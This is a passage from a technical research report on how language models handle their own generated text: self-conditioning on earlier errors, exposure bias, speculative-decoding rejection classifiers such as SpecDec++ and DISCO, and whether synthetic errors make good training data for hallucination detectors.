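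Even after a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further fall self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy over many turns. Given a flawless history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect at turn 100. But they still showed self-conditioning, losing accuracy steadily as the share of errors rose.

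Sinha and colleagues suggest that in-context learning causes this. Developers often put worked examples in a prompt because the model picks up the pattern. A history of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and its most likely continuation may be another wrong total. If so, there is little reason to expect larger models to avoid the problem, since they are better at picking up patterns.

The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read a published collection of failed runs by agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because a transcript doesn't show whether an agent failed again because it read its first failure or because the task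 was hard.

### Thinking, checking and forgetting

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely text. Or it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected never referred back to earlier answers. Giving the Gemma3 models a history with step-by-step working did not have the same effect.

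Asking a model to check its previous total before each turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves.

Showing the model less of its history worked better. Gemma3-12B lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. The running sum suits this remedy unusually well because it requires only the last total from the history. But *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result on 48 conversational tasks. Leaving the assistant's own replies out of the context raised success on the final turn from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout gained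 10 points, which was not statistically significant. This comparison removes good replies along with bad ones, so it doesn't show that mistakes caused the lower success rates.

Removing errors from an agent's history is riskier when the agent has changed something outside the conversation. If it deleted the wrong file, erasing the record of the deletion doesn't bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) states its main finding in its title. It also points out that experiments on self-conditioning haven't included an outside world for the model to change, so they can't separate the effect of reading about an error from the effect of its consequences.

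### Old mistakes and new ones

A single accuracy figure can also combine several kinds of failure. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without thinking mode, reading its own earlier answers throughout. At each step the model numbered the record, copied its code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. Serval scored these components separately over 20 runs, and then repeated the runs with a block of irrelevant text before every step:

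| Component | Errors without the extra text | Effect of the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising duplicates | 0.0019 per step up to step 200, 0.011 after | No clear change |
| Copying and adding | 0.004 to 0.005 per step throughout | No clear change |
| Counting the records | None in 8,000 steps | Count went wrong in all 20 runs |

Duplicate errors seem to rise late in a run even without earlier mistakes. Some of the rise comes from codes that first appeared 150 or 300 steps before, which by design can recur only late in a run. For short gaps, the model did no worse late than early. The rest comes from false alarms, which rose from one before step 200 to 39 after, perhaps because the model had more codes to confuse. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are weak evidence, but they suggest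 that self-conditioning doesn't cause all of the decline in long tasks.

The count behaved differently. Around step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's latest line to the true count plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, none of those later steps would be an error, because each correctly adds 1 to the previous number. The model carried the old mistake forward without making new ones. This is a different problem from self-conditioning, though a user would find the output just as wrong.

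The model could recover when it was given the correct count from outside its own history. When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. These reminders also prevented errors caused by irrelevant text. In 200-step runs with such text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with a reminder at every step. Neutral text of the same length gave no protection. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

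Serval tested a trivial counting task and, in these experiments, one small model, so the figures won't carry over to other tasks. They do show that whether a model recovers is too broad a question, because it can handle one component of a task reliably while failing at another in the same run.

### Errors inside the reasoning

Thinking can protect a model from wrong answers in earlier turns, but the reasoning is also self-generated and may contain errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested the effect of such errors by planting a wrong first step in the reasoning, where the model would treat it as its own work. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.7% to 11.4% for most of the open reasoning models tested, and only Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected.

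*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models from 7 to 671 billion parameters. Planted errors lowered the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1, but every model corrected some of the errors. On one set of mathematics problems, the ordinary models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model. So a model can recover from errors without being trained to reason at length.

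A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model detected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that fix a planted error from models that silently bypass it and still reach the right answer. Models fixed the error in 27% of the continuations.

Self-generated text can also help a great deal. When Sinha and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, DeepSeek-V3 could add up only a handful of dictionary entries in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. The latter two did far better because they read long stretches of their own writing, so a prefix is evidently not harmful just because the model wrote it.

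### Training on self-generated prefixes

The original premise of exposure bias was that a model meets its own text only after training. For many current models that is no longer true, because developers follow teacher forcing with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a checker or another model gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training looks for the parameters with the highest expected reward:

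$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each update raises the probability of every token in an answer that scored above average and lowers it for every token in an answer that scored below. Suppose a model makes an error at token 40, corrects it at token 60 and still gets the right result, and the answer scores above average. The update makes both the correction and the error more likely, so updates from answers without the error have to outweigh the effect on the error. Reference text rarely contains such corrections. Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning for text generators in 2015.

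On-policy distillation, which goes back to work by Agarwal and colleagues in 2024, replaces the single reward per answer with the teacher's own distribution for the next token at each prefix the student has written. With $p_S$ for the student and $p_T$ for the teacher, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

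where $D$ is a measure of divergence and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, and it has the same weak point when the student's passage is flawed. A teacher prone to self-conditioning would presumably recommend more errors.

Early evidence suggests that training a model on its own text changes how it handles that text. He and colleagues applied their next-token ratio to ScratchGAN, a generator that learns from its own samples without any teacher forcing. Most of ScratchGAN's ratios were below 1, meaning that it predicted better after its own prefixes than after reference ones. The ratios for RankGAN, which starts with teacher forcing as current models do, stayed slightly above 1. But ScratchGAN still wrote worse text than a teacher-forced model, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that a model writes well.

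The benefit of on-policy data is harder to isolate in current models. Turning on thinking in Qwen3 changes the reasoning and the visible history, and also introduces the effects of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 differs from the models it outperformed in size and training data. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts with the same amount of feedback, one on self-generated prefixes and one on reference prefixes, then compare how they recover from the same errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) indirectly supports the value of on-policy data, since it found that training on invented errors did not teach models to correct their own. However, a wrong first step still hurt most of the reasoning models, so their training did not fully solve the problem.

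Even a perfect match between training and generation would cover only the prompts and tools that developers used in training. A new prompt leads the model to write new prefixes, which it may handle badly even after practising on millions of others. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers over 36 turns, with either their own earlier replies or the true ones in the history. With three light prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. With one over-specified prompt, models that read their own replies drifted from the true ones within ten turns and did not recover. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, which it made correctly when given the true history. A developer who tested only the light prompts would have concluded that these models cope well with their own replies.

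## Can a classifier trained on mixed text predict which tokens will be rejected?

Collecting a model's own text takes time, so engineers sometimes train on a mixture of it and reference text. Scheduled sampling used such a mixture in 2015 to train text generators. SpecDec++, a 2024 method, uses one to train a classifier that predicts which of a small model's tokens a larger model will reject. These rejections make a good test case because a formula gives the exact probability of each one, so nobody has to label them by hand.

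### Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling changes the prefix the network reads but not the reference token it has to predict. Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this makes the method inconsistent, meaning a network can learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and capacity.

His proof uses texts of two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Write $P$ for the distribution of reference text, $Q$ for the network's distribution and $\varepsilon$ for the probability of keeping the reference token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

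$$\mathrm{KL}[P(x_1)\,\|\,Q(x_1)] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}[P(x_2\mid z)\,\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)] + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}[P(x_2)\,\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)]$$

where $z$ is the first token the network reads. The last term causes the trouble. It covers the cases in which the network reads its own first token and then has to predict the second token of a reference text whose beginning it never saw. The best it can do is predict how often each token comes second in general.

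Suppose half the reference texts are "hot soup" and half are "cold beer". When the network's own sample "cold" replaces the reference token, the loss still takes the second word of the reference text as the target, and half the time that word is "soup". If the network is given the reference token with probability $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it does best by predicting "beer" after "cold" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a quarter of its texts will be "cold soup" or "hot beer". As $\varepsilon$ falls towards zero, the first word stops affecting the best prediction. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a network towards memorising which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the prefix. Such a network would recover well from its mistakes, but only because its predictions would no longer depend on the earlier tokens.

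Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling still improved captions because training ended before the network got that far. The image probably helped too, since it narrows down the next word whatever the network has written so far.

*Professor Forcing* points out that the reference token becomes a less reliable target after the network has written several tokens in a row, and that keeping these runs short reduces the problem. This fits a result from Bengio and colleagues. When they chose at random once per sentence, instead of once per token, whether the network read reference tokens or its own, captions were as poor as when it always read its own. They blamed errors that grew early in training, but targets that no longer fit the network's own text could have had the same effect.

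### How speculative decoding accepts and rejects tokens

A large language model needs a full pass through its network for every token it writes. It can also score many tokens of an existing text in one pass, which takes about as long. Speculative decoding uses this to save time. A small, fast draft model writes several tokens, and the large target model scores them all at once. The target model then goes through them in order and accepts each with probability

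$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

where $p$ is the target model's probability for the token and $q$ is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own.

For example, if $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, the target model accepts the token with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The table puts this token, "walk", into a complete set of invented probabilities for the word after "I took a":

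| Next token | Draft model's $q$ | Target model's $p$ | Chance of acceptance | Output from accepted drafts | Output from replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| long | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| short | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The target model draws replacements in proportion to $\max(p-q, 0)$, so the only possible replacement here is "long". The last two columns add up to $p$ in every row, so the user's text has exactly the target model's distribution but arrives sooner. Averaged over the draft model's choices, the chance of acceptance is 0.8. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) notes that this average always equals one minus the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ (half the sum of their absolute differences).

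### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the two models assign a token different probabilities, not that the token is false or harmful. The target model rejects "walk" in "I took a walk" 40% of the time, even though the sentence is correct English. If both models give a wrong date the same probability, the target model always accepts it. So a classifier that predicts rejections is a different tool from a detector of false or deceptive output, even if it reads the same kind of internal activations.

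Whether a token is accepted also depends on the acceptance rule. In greedy decoding, the target model accepts only its own most probable token, so it would always reject "walk". Some software accepts any token whose probability exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest one. With a fraction of 0.4, "walk" is always accepted, because its probability of 0.3 is more than 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The same token after the same prefix therefore has an acceptance probability of 0.6, 0 or 1 under three common rules.

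Sharma also calculated the minimum KL divergence between the two models that makes a greedy rejection possible. By his formula, it is 0.051 if the target model's top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, but only about 0.0002 if they have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44. So even a very good draft model can have tokens rejected where the target model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, and either token may be a good choice there.

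### How SpecDec++ builds its training text

Speculative decoding usually drafts a fixed number of tokens each time. Drafting too many wastes computation on tokens after the first rejection, while drafting too few makes the target model run more often. *SpecDec++* (Huang, Guo and Wang, 2024) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the target and the 7-billion one as the draft model. A pass took 0.112 seconds for the target model and 0.0234 for the draft model. On instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the best fixed length raised the speed from 9.3 to 17.6 tokens per second. The paper calculates that, in greedy decoding, knowing in advance exactly where the models disagree would raise the speed to 27.1.

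SpecDec++ tries to predict where to stop. Huang and colleagues trained its classifier as follows:

1. The target model answers a prompt. Its tokens $X_1, \dots, X_N$ are the reference text.
2. At every position $i$, the draft model reads the prompt and $X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}$ and samples a single token $Y_i$.
3. The label $P_i$ is the chance that the target model would accept $Y_i$ after that reference prefix, $\min(1, p/q)$.
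4. A random draw at each position picks either $X_i$ or $Y_i$, which produces a mixed sequence $Z$.
5. The draft model reads $Z$, and a small network reads the draft model's final embeddings and predicts $P_i$ at each position that holds a draft token. The loss skips the positions that hold reference tokens.

In the terminology of this report, the small network is a probe. Its loss at each draft token is

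$$-\,w_{\text{acc}}\,P_i \log \hat P_i \;-\; w_{\text{rej}}\,(1-P_i)\log(1-\hat P_i)$$

where $\hat P_i$ is the predicted chance of acceptance. Most draft tokens have a high chance of acceptance, so a classifier could score well by predicting acceptance nearly every time. Huang and colleagues therefore set $w_{\text{acc}}$ to 1 and tried values of 1, 3, 6 and 12 for $w_{\text{rej}}$.

An invented example shows what the classifier reads:

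| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token $X$ | I | took | a | long | walk |
| Draft token $Y$, sampled after the reference prefix | We | went | the | walk | nap |
| Mixed sequence $Z$ | We | went | a | walk | nap |

Each draft token made sense after its own reference prefix, but together they make a sentence that neither model would write. Only 15% of the tokens in $Z$ come from the target model, according to the appendix. Huang and colleagues call this value aggressive and chose it because more draft tokens give more labels per pass and the two models often agree anyway. In their greedy test, the models disagreed on about one token in six, so real mixed sequences are less garbled than this one, though sampling would make disagreements more frequent.

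### When to stop drafting

In use, SpecDec++ multiplies the predictions for the current draft and stops when the estimated chance of at least one rejection exceeds a threshold $h$:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \hat P_i > h$$

Take a threshold of 0.7 and predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. After one token the estimated chance of a rejection is 0.1. It rises to 0.28 after two tokens, 0.568 after three and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.784 after four, so drafting stops after the fourth token. (The published pseudocode samples a fifth token before it makes this check. The pass that produces the fourth token's embedding also produces the probabilities for the fifth token, so the extra token costs almost nothing.)

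The product rule has some theoretical support. Huang and colleagues proved that stopping is the better choice once the true chance of a rejection passes a threshold. That threshold depends on a constant they couldn't estimate, so they chose $h$ by trying five values.

However, 0.784 isn't necessarily a 78% chance of a rejection, because the extra weight on rejections distorts the predictions. For a token whose true chance of acceptance is $P$, the weighted loss is lowest at a prediction of

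$$\hat P = \frac{P}{P + w_{\text{rej}}(1-P)}$$

With a weight of 6, a classifier that fitted its loss perfectly would predict 0.6 for a token that the target model accepts 90% of the time. Correcting all four predictions for the weight gives true acceptance chances of about 0.98, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.86, and only a 27% chance of at least one rejection. The experimental results are consistent with this: classifiers with a weight of 6 mostly worked best with a threshold of 0.7, while those without extra weight nearly always worked best with 0.3.

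### The prefixes still don't match

The classifier's labels, its training inputs and its inputs in use involve three different kinds of prefix:

- The label for a draft token assumes that everything before it is the target model's own response.
- During training, the classifier reads that token after a mixed prefix.
- In use, it reads the token after a run of consecutive draft tokens, each of which the draft model chose after reading the ones before.

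In the example, the label for "walk" is its chance of acceptance after "I took a", but the classifier's input is "We went a walk". Scheduled sampling has the same fault. Mixing trains the classifier on prefixes that contain draft tokens, but not on how those tokens change the chance of acceptance.

Huang and colleagues warn that the shift between training and use may make the classifier overconfident about acceptance. Even a small error per token compounds, because the stopping rule multiplies the predictions. Suppose the classifier predicts a 0.95 chance of acceptance for each of ten tokens when the true chance is 0.90. The estimated chance of at least one rejection is then $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$, while the true chance is $1 - 0.90^{10} = 0.65$. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule would end the draft after 12 tokens if the predictions were accurate. With the overconfident predictions, it would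 not end the draft until 24 tokens, past the limit of 20 that Huang and colleagues set as a safeguard.

Speculative decoding limits the harm from this kind of error. The target model checks the draft after 20 tokens at most, so the draft model never conditions on a long stretch of its own unchecked text. If the target model rejects a token, it discards the later ones too, so the predictions for those don't matter. A bad prediction wastes only time, since the target model still determines what the user sees.

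Better labels were also available. The target model can score any text, including real drafts, and ordinary speculative decoding already computes both $p$ and $q$ for every token it checks. A classifier trained on those records would learn from the draft model's own consecutive tokens, with the target model serving as the expert, as in DAgger. Huang and colleagues don't compare their mixture with this alternative, so their results don't show how much the mismatch reduces accuracy.

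### Faster text is weak evidence of accurate predictions

SpecDec++ did make speculative decoding faster. The baseline here is ordinary speculative decoding with the best fixed draft length:

| Prompts | Baseline, tokens per second | SpecDec++, tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 17.62 | 18.88 | 7.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.14 | 20.95 | 9.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 18.55 | 20.61 | 11.1% |

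Huang and colleagues calculated these speeds from counts of tokens and passes, and the results agreed with their clock times to within 6.2%. The comparison slightly favours SpecDec++, because they could choose its best setting on each dataset from a hundred combinations of classifier and threshold, but the baseline's from only seven lengths. One combination reached at least 99.3% of the best speed on all three datasets, though, so the extra choice can't explain much of the gain. The classifier was trained only on Alpaca prompts, and the gains were larger on mathematics and programming, so it evidently still worked on new kinds of prompt.

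None of this measures how often the classifier is right. The appendix compares 20 versions that differ in depth and in the weight on rejections. Their average KL divergence from the true acceptance probabilities ranged from 0.38 to 0.87, mostly because of differences in the weight. Yet with a suitable threshold for each version, the slowest was within 4% of the fastest on every dataset, and all 20 beat the fixed lengths.

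Tuning the threshold can compensate for a lot of error in the classifier's probabilities. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.45 would make the overconfident classifier, which predicts 0.95 instead of 0.90, stop at the right place, after 12 tokens. This works even if the probabilities are badly off, as long as the classifier ranks drafts correctly by risk. Tuning helps less if the overconfidence varies, for instance if it grows as the prefix fills with draft tokens.

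The appendix includes no tests of other mixing ratios and no calibration curve, which would show whether the target model accepts 80% of tokens with a predicted acceptance probability of 0.8. The obvious check would compare predicted and actual acceptance at each position of real drafts.

### Training on reference prefixes alone

*Dynamic Speculation Lookahead Accelerates Speculative Decoding of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler classifier called DISCO. For its training data, the target model generates a response, and the draft model proposes one token at each position, given the response up to that point. A proposed token is labelled "accepted" if it matches the target model's token. The training data therefore contains no mixed sequences. DISCO's inputs are the draft model's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of its distribution (a measure of how spread out it is) and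 the token's position, without the text or the embeddings.

DISCO's main tests used greedy decoding, which removes most of the mismatch that might otherwise make it suffer more from exposure bias than SpecDec++. In greedy decoding, an accepted token is always the one the target model would have written. Until the first rejection, the draft is therefore word for word the target model's own response, and a reference prefix is exactly what the draft model reads in use. DISCO gets unfamiliar prefixes only after it has missed a rejection. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, make the same point about using reference prefixes to train draft models, and add that these prefixes are only an approximation when the models sample. A target model that samples might accept "short" where the stored response has "long", and from then on the stored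 response no longer matches the text being generated.

DISCO reduced the time per token by an average of 10.3% compared with the best fixed length, ranging from 4.9% on Alpaca to 13.6% on news summaries. A version trained on one set of programming tasks saved 11.4% on another. In a single test with sampling, on the news summaries, DISCO was about 9% faster than a fixed length of five, so it still saved time when reference prefixes were only an approximation.

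Unlike SpecDec++, DISCO has reported F1 scores for its predictions, which balance false alarms against misses on a scale up to 100. It scored 95 on programming tasks, 88 on summaries and 77 on Alpaca, while the best fixed lengths scored 85, 76 and 68. However, the paper's account of the errors implies that F1 here measures how well DISCO predicts acceptance, which is the common case. On Alpaca, the target model accepted an average of 2.4 tokens before each mismatch, or about 71% of all tokens, so predicting acceptance every time would score about 83, higher than DISCO's 77. F1 is therefore a poor measure of how well DISCO predicts rejections, and DISCO's speed is better evidence that it is useful.

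Both classifiers made decoding roughly 10% faster than a well-chosen fixed length. This doesn't show whether mixing helps, because the classifiers used different models, inputs and acceptance rules. A fair test would train the SpecDec++ classifier twice, once on mixed prefixes and once on reference prefixes.

### Changing the draft model instead

Two projects from 2026 train the draft model to produce more acceptable tokens, where the earlier classifiers only predict which ones will fail. Xia and colleagues kept the reference prefixes and changed the loss. Draft models usually learn to match the target model's distribution, but a small model can't match it everywhere, and the best overall match needn't give the most accepted tokens. Their loss instead maximises the expected number of accepted tokens in a draft of up to $\gamma$ tokens:

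$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{k=1}^{\gamma}\prod_{j=1}^{k} a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the chance that the target model accepts token $j$ after accepting all the earlier ones. If every $a_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma = 3$, this is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 tokens.

Xia and colleagues tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 draft model with an 8-billion-parameter target. When the models sampled at temperature 1, their loss raised the average number of accepted tokens from 5.00 to 5.75. In greedy decoding it did slightly worse than the standard loss (4.43 against 4.49), and the best alternative reached only 4.51. The large gain therefore came in sampling, where reference prefixes are only approximate, even though the draft model trained only on those prefixes. Evidently, using a loss that ignored the acceptance rule had by itself reduced the number of accepted tokens considerably. The result doesn't show how much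 more the draft model would gain from training on its own drafts.

Xia and colleagues also found that training and use differ in where drafts begin. In training, every position in a response counts as a possible starting point. In use, a draft starts only where the previous one ended, and some positions are much more likely starting points than others. They derive weights to correct for this, but their main comparison has no results for the weighted loss.

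*Variational Speculative Decoding* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the text that the draft model learns from. Many current systems draft several continuations at once and let the target model pick from them, but ordinary training improves only one, the greedy path. Zou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with a draft model from EAGLE-3, a strong earlier method, and found that the target model finally accepted the greedy path in only 36% of cases.

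In their method, the draft model samples its own continuations during training, and the target model checks them. The training penalises a rejected continuation more heavily if the draft model was confident in it, which addresses overconfidence on the draft model's own text. Across four target models, with greedy decoding and with sampling, average speed rose by 5.7% to 12.6% over EAGLE-3. The training started from EAGLE-3's finished draft models, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

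Neither project trains a classifier, but both would affect the accuracy of one. If the draft model in the earlier example learns to give "walk" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the chance of acceptance rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the sentence and the target model haven't changed. A classifier trained on the old draft model would still predict a 40% chance of rejection.

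## Do invented or borrowed errors resemble a model's own?

There is no formula that correctly labels false statements or lies, as there is for rejected draft tokens. Someone has to read the text and judge it, and errors can be rare, so researchers often produce errors deliberately or take them from another model. A detector trained on these errors can score almost perfectly on more of the same kind but do little better than guessing on the errors a model makes in ordinary use.

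### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose a museum's website gives its Sunday opening time as 10, and a test set contains the answer "The museum opens at 9 on Sundays". The mistake could have got there in four ways:

- A natural error is one the model makes unprompted. A visitor asked an ordinary question and the model got the time wrong.
- An elicited error is one that somebody asked for. A researcher told the model to mislead visitors, and it did.
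- A synthetic error is an edit. A person or a program took a correct answer and changed 10 to 9.
- A borrowed error comes from another model, which was answering the same question.

The sentence is identical each time, but the four methods produce different mixtures of errors. An editor who needs a mistake in every answer will look for a number to change. A model might copy all the numbers correctly but add that students get in free, which the website never mentions.

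Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort tests for hallucination detectors along similar lines in their review, *Mycelium*. (A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or isn't supported by the source the model was given.) Between natural and synthetic tests they place a semi-natural group, in which a model makes real errors under conditions arranged to provoke them. For example, PsiloQA withholds the text needed to answer the question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user questions that are likely to cause errors. Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, although they don't test this. Their natural group includes borrowed errors because they classify tests without considering which model will be deployed.

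### Learning the marks of the method

A detector can go wrong even if nothing is wrong with how it was trained. If every error in the training set was introduced by editing and every good answer was left unedited, the detector can achieve the same training loss by recognizing edits as by recognizing errors, and traces of editing may be easier to find.

Most of the studies below report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen good answer, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. If three errors score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two good answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the error scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common errors are.

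Suppose editing leaves a slightly odd phrase in 95% of the edited answers, and the same kind of phrase occurs in 5% of the untouched ones. A detector that looks only for the phrase has an AUC of 0.95 on a test set built the same way. After release, nobody edits the answers, so the phrase appears in 5% of replies whether they are right or wrong, and the detector's AUC drops to 0.5.

Authorship can also be such a mark. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, trained classifiers to distinguish human text from text by the small language models of the time. Each passage had 160 tokens, of which a model had written at most 40. One classifier was right 91.7% of the time on passages from books, where guessing would give 50%. So if the correct answers in a training set come from people and the errors come from a model, a classifier could do very well on it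 just by recognising the author.

The marks of authorship carry over to other models only in part. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the same classifier on Wikipedia passages continued by one of two generators, a convolutional network or a small transformer, and tested it on both:

| Generator in training | Accuracy on convolutional text | Accuracy on transformer text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 92.9% | 81.2% |
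| Transformer | 86.5% | 87.9% |

The classifier trained on the transformer's text, which was harder to spot, was less affected by a change of generator. A new subject reduced performance more than a new generator did. The classifier trained on books fell to 63.5% on news and 59.1% on Wikipedia, but one trained on all three scored 90.4%, 88.5% and 80.9%.

A larger classifier, trained on all three collections, was then tested on text with both a new subject and a new generator, GPT-2. With top-k sampling, its accuracy ranged from 93% for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 79% for the largest. With plain sampling, accuracy was between 55% and 66%, and changing only the decoding method lowered it from 93% to 66% for the smallest version. These generators are long obsolete, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. But they show that a classifier can be excellent at recognising the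 text it was trained on and poor at recognising other text that serves the same purpose.

### Edited and natural hallucinations

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, compared natural and synthetic errors directly. They gave Llama 2 13B three tasks in which the prompt contains all the facts the model needs:

- summarising a news article
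- replying in a conversation, using a supplied sentence of background knowledge
- describing a restaurant from a list of its attributes

Three annotators marked the words in each response that the prompt didn't support. The study counts an unsupported statement as a hallucination even if it is true. 28% of the summaries, 70% of the conversational replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained at least one hallucination.

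The researchers built the synthetic errors from human-written reference text. For summarization, they used an existing set of reference summaries that people had edited to add mistakes. For the other two tasks, they kept the human response and changed facts in the prompt so that it no longer supported the response. In one example, they changed a sentence calling Elvis Presley one of the century's most significant cultural icons to call him one of its least well-known musicians.

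They trained probes on Llama's activations for both kinds of text. These activations depend only on the text so far, so nobody needs to record them while the model writes. Forced decoding reproduces them by feeding a stored prompt and response back through the model. It works equally well on text the model didn't write, so probes can also train on human-written responses.

The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) and recall (the share of errors that the probe flags). "Tuned coin" means flagging responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1.

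| Trained on | Tested on | Summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Tuned coin | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The restaurant column is the most worrying. A developer who trained and tested a probe on synthetic errors would see an F1 of 0.99 and reasonably think it worked, but the same kind of probe did no better than random guessing on Llama's own errors. In conversation, it beat random guessing by only 0.04. On summaries, synthetic errors were useful for training, although natural ones were still better.

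Transfer in the other direction worked well in two of the tasks. Probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on synthetic ones. Flagging every response would score 0.67, since half of the synthetic responses contain an error. Perhaps the natural errors were varied enough to include some like the synthetic ones, while the synthetic errors covered only a small part of what Llama gets wrong.

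Summaries were the exception, and 0.17 is an astonishingly low score. If a probe flags a share $r$ of the errors and a share $a$ of the good responses, then on a balanced test set

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r+a}$$

If $F_1 = 0.17$, $r$ is between 0.09 and 0.19 whatever the value of $a$, so the probe missed more than four fifths of the edited mistakes. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation rules may partly explain this result, since another group built the edited summaries. The synthetic training set for summaries was also smaller than the natural one, though the two sets were the same size for the other two tasks.

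People wrote even the error-free responses in the synthetic data, so a probe trained on it gets no examples of Llama's own correct writing. Some of the lost accuracy in the table may therefore come from training on off-policy text in general rather than from the artificiality of the mistakes. Editing errors into Llama's own correct responses would have separated the two effects.

### Tests that contain the answer

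The same problem can affect a whole field if researchers share the same synthetic tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, ran 22 detection methods on six public test sets. They found that four of the sets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. (They call these sets "teacher-forced", which here has nothing to do with how anyone trained the model.)

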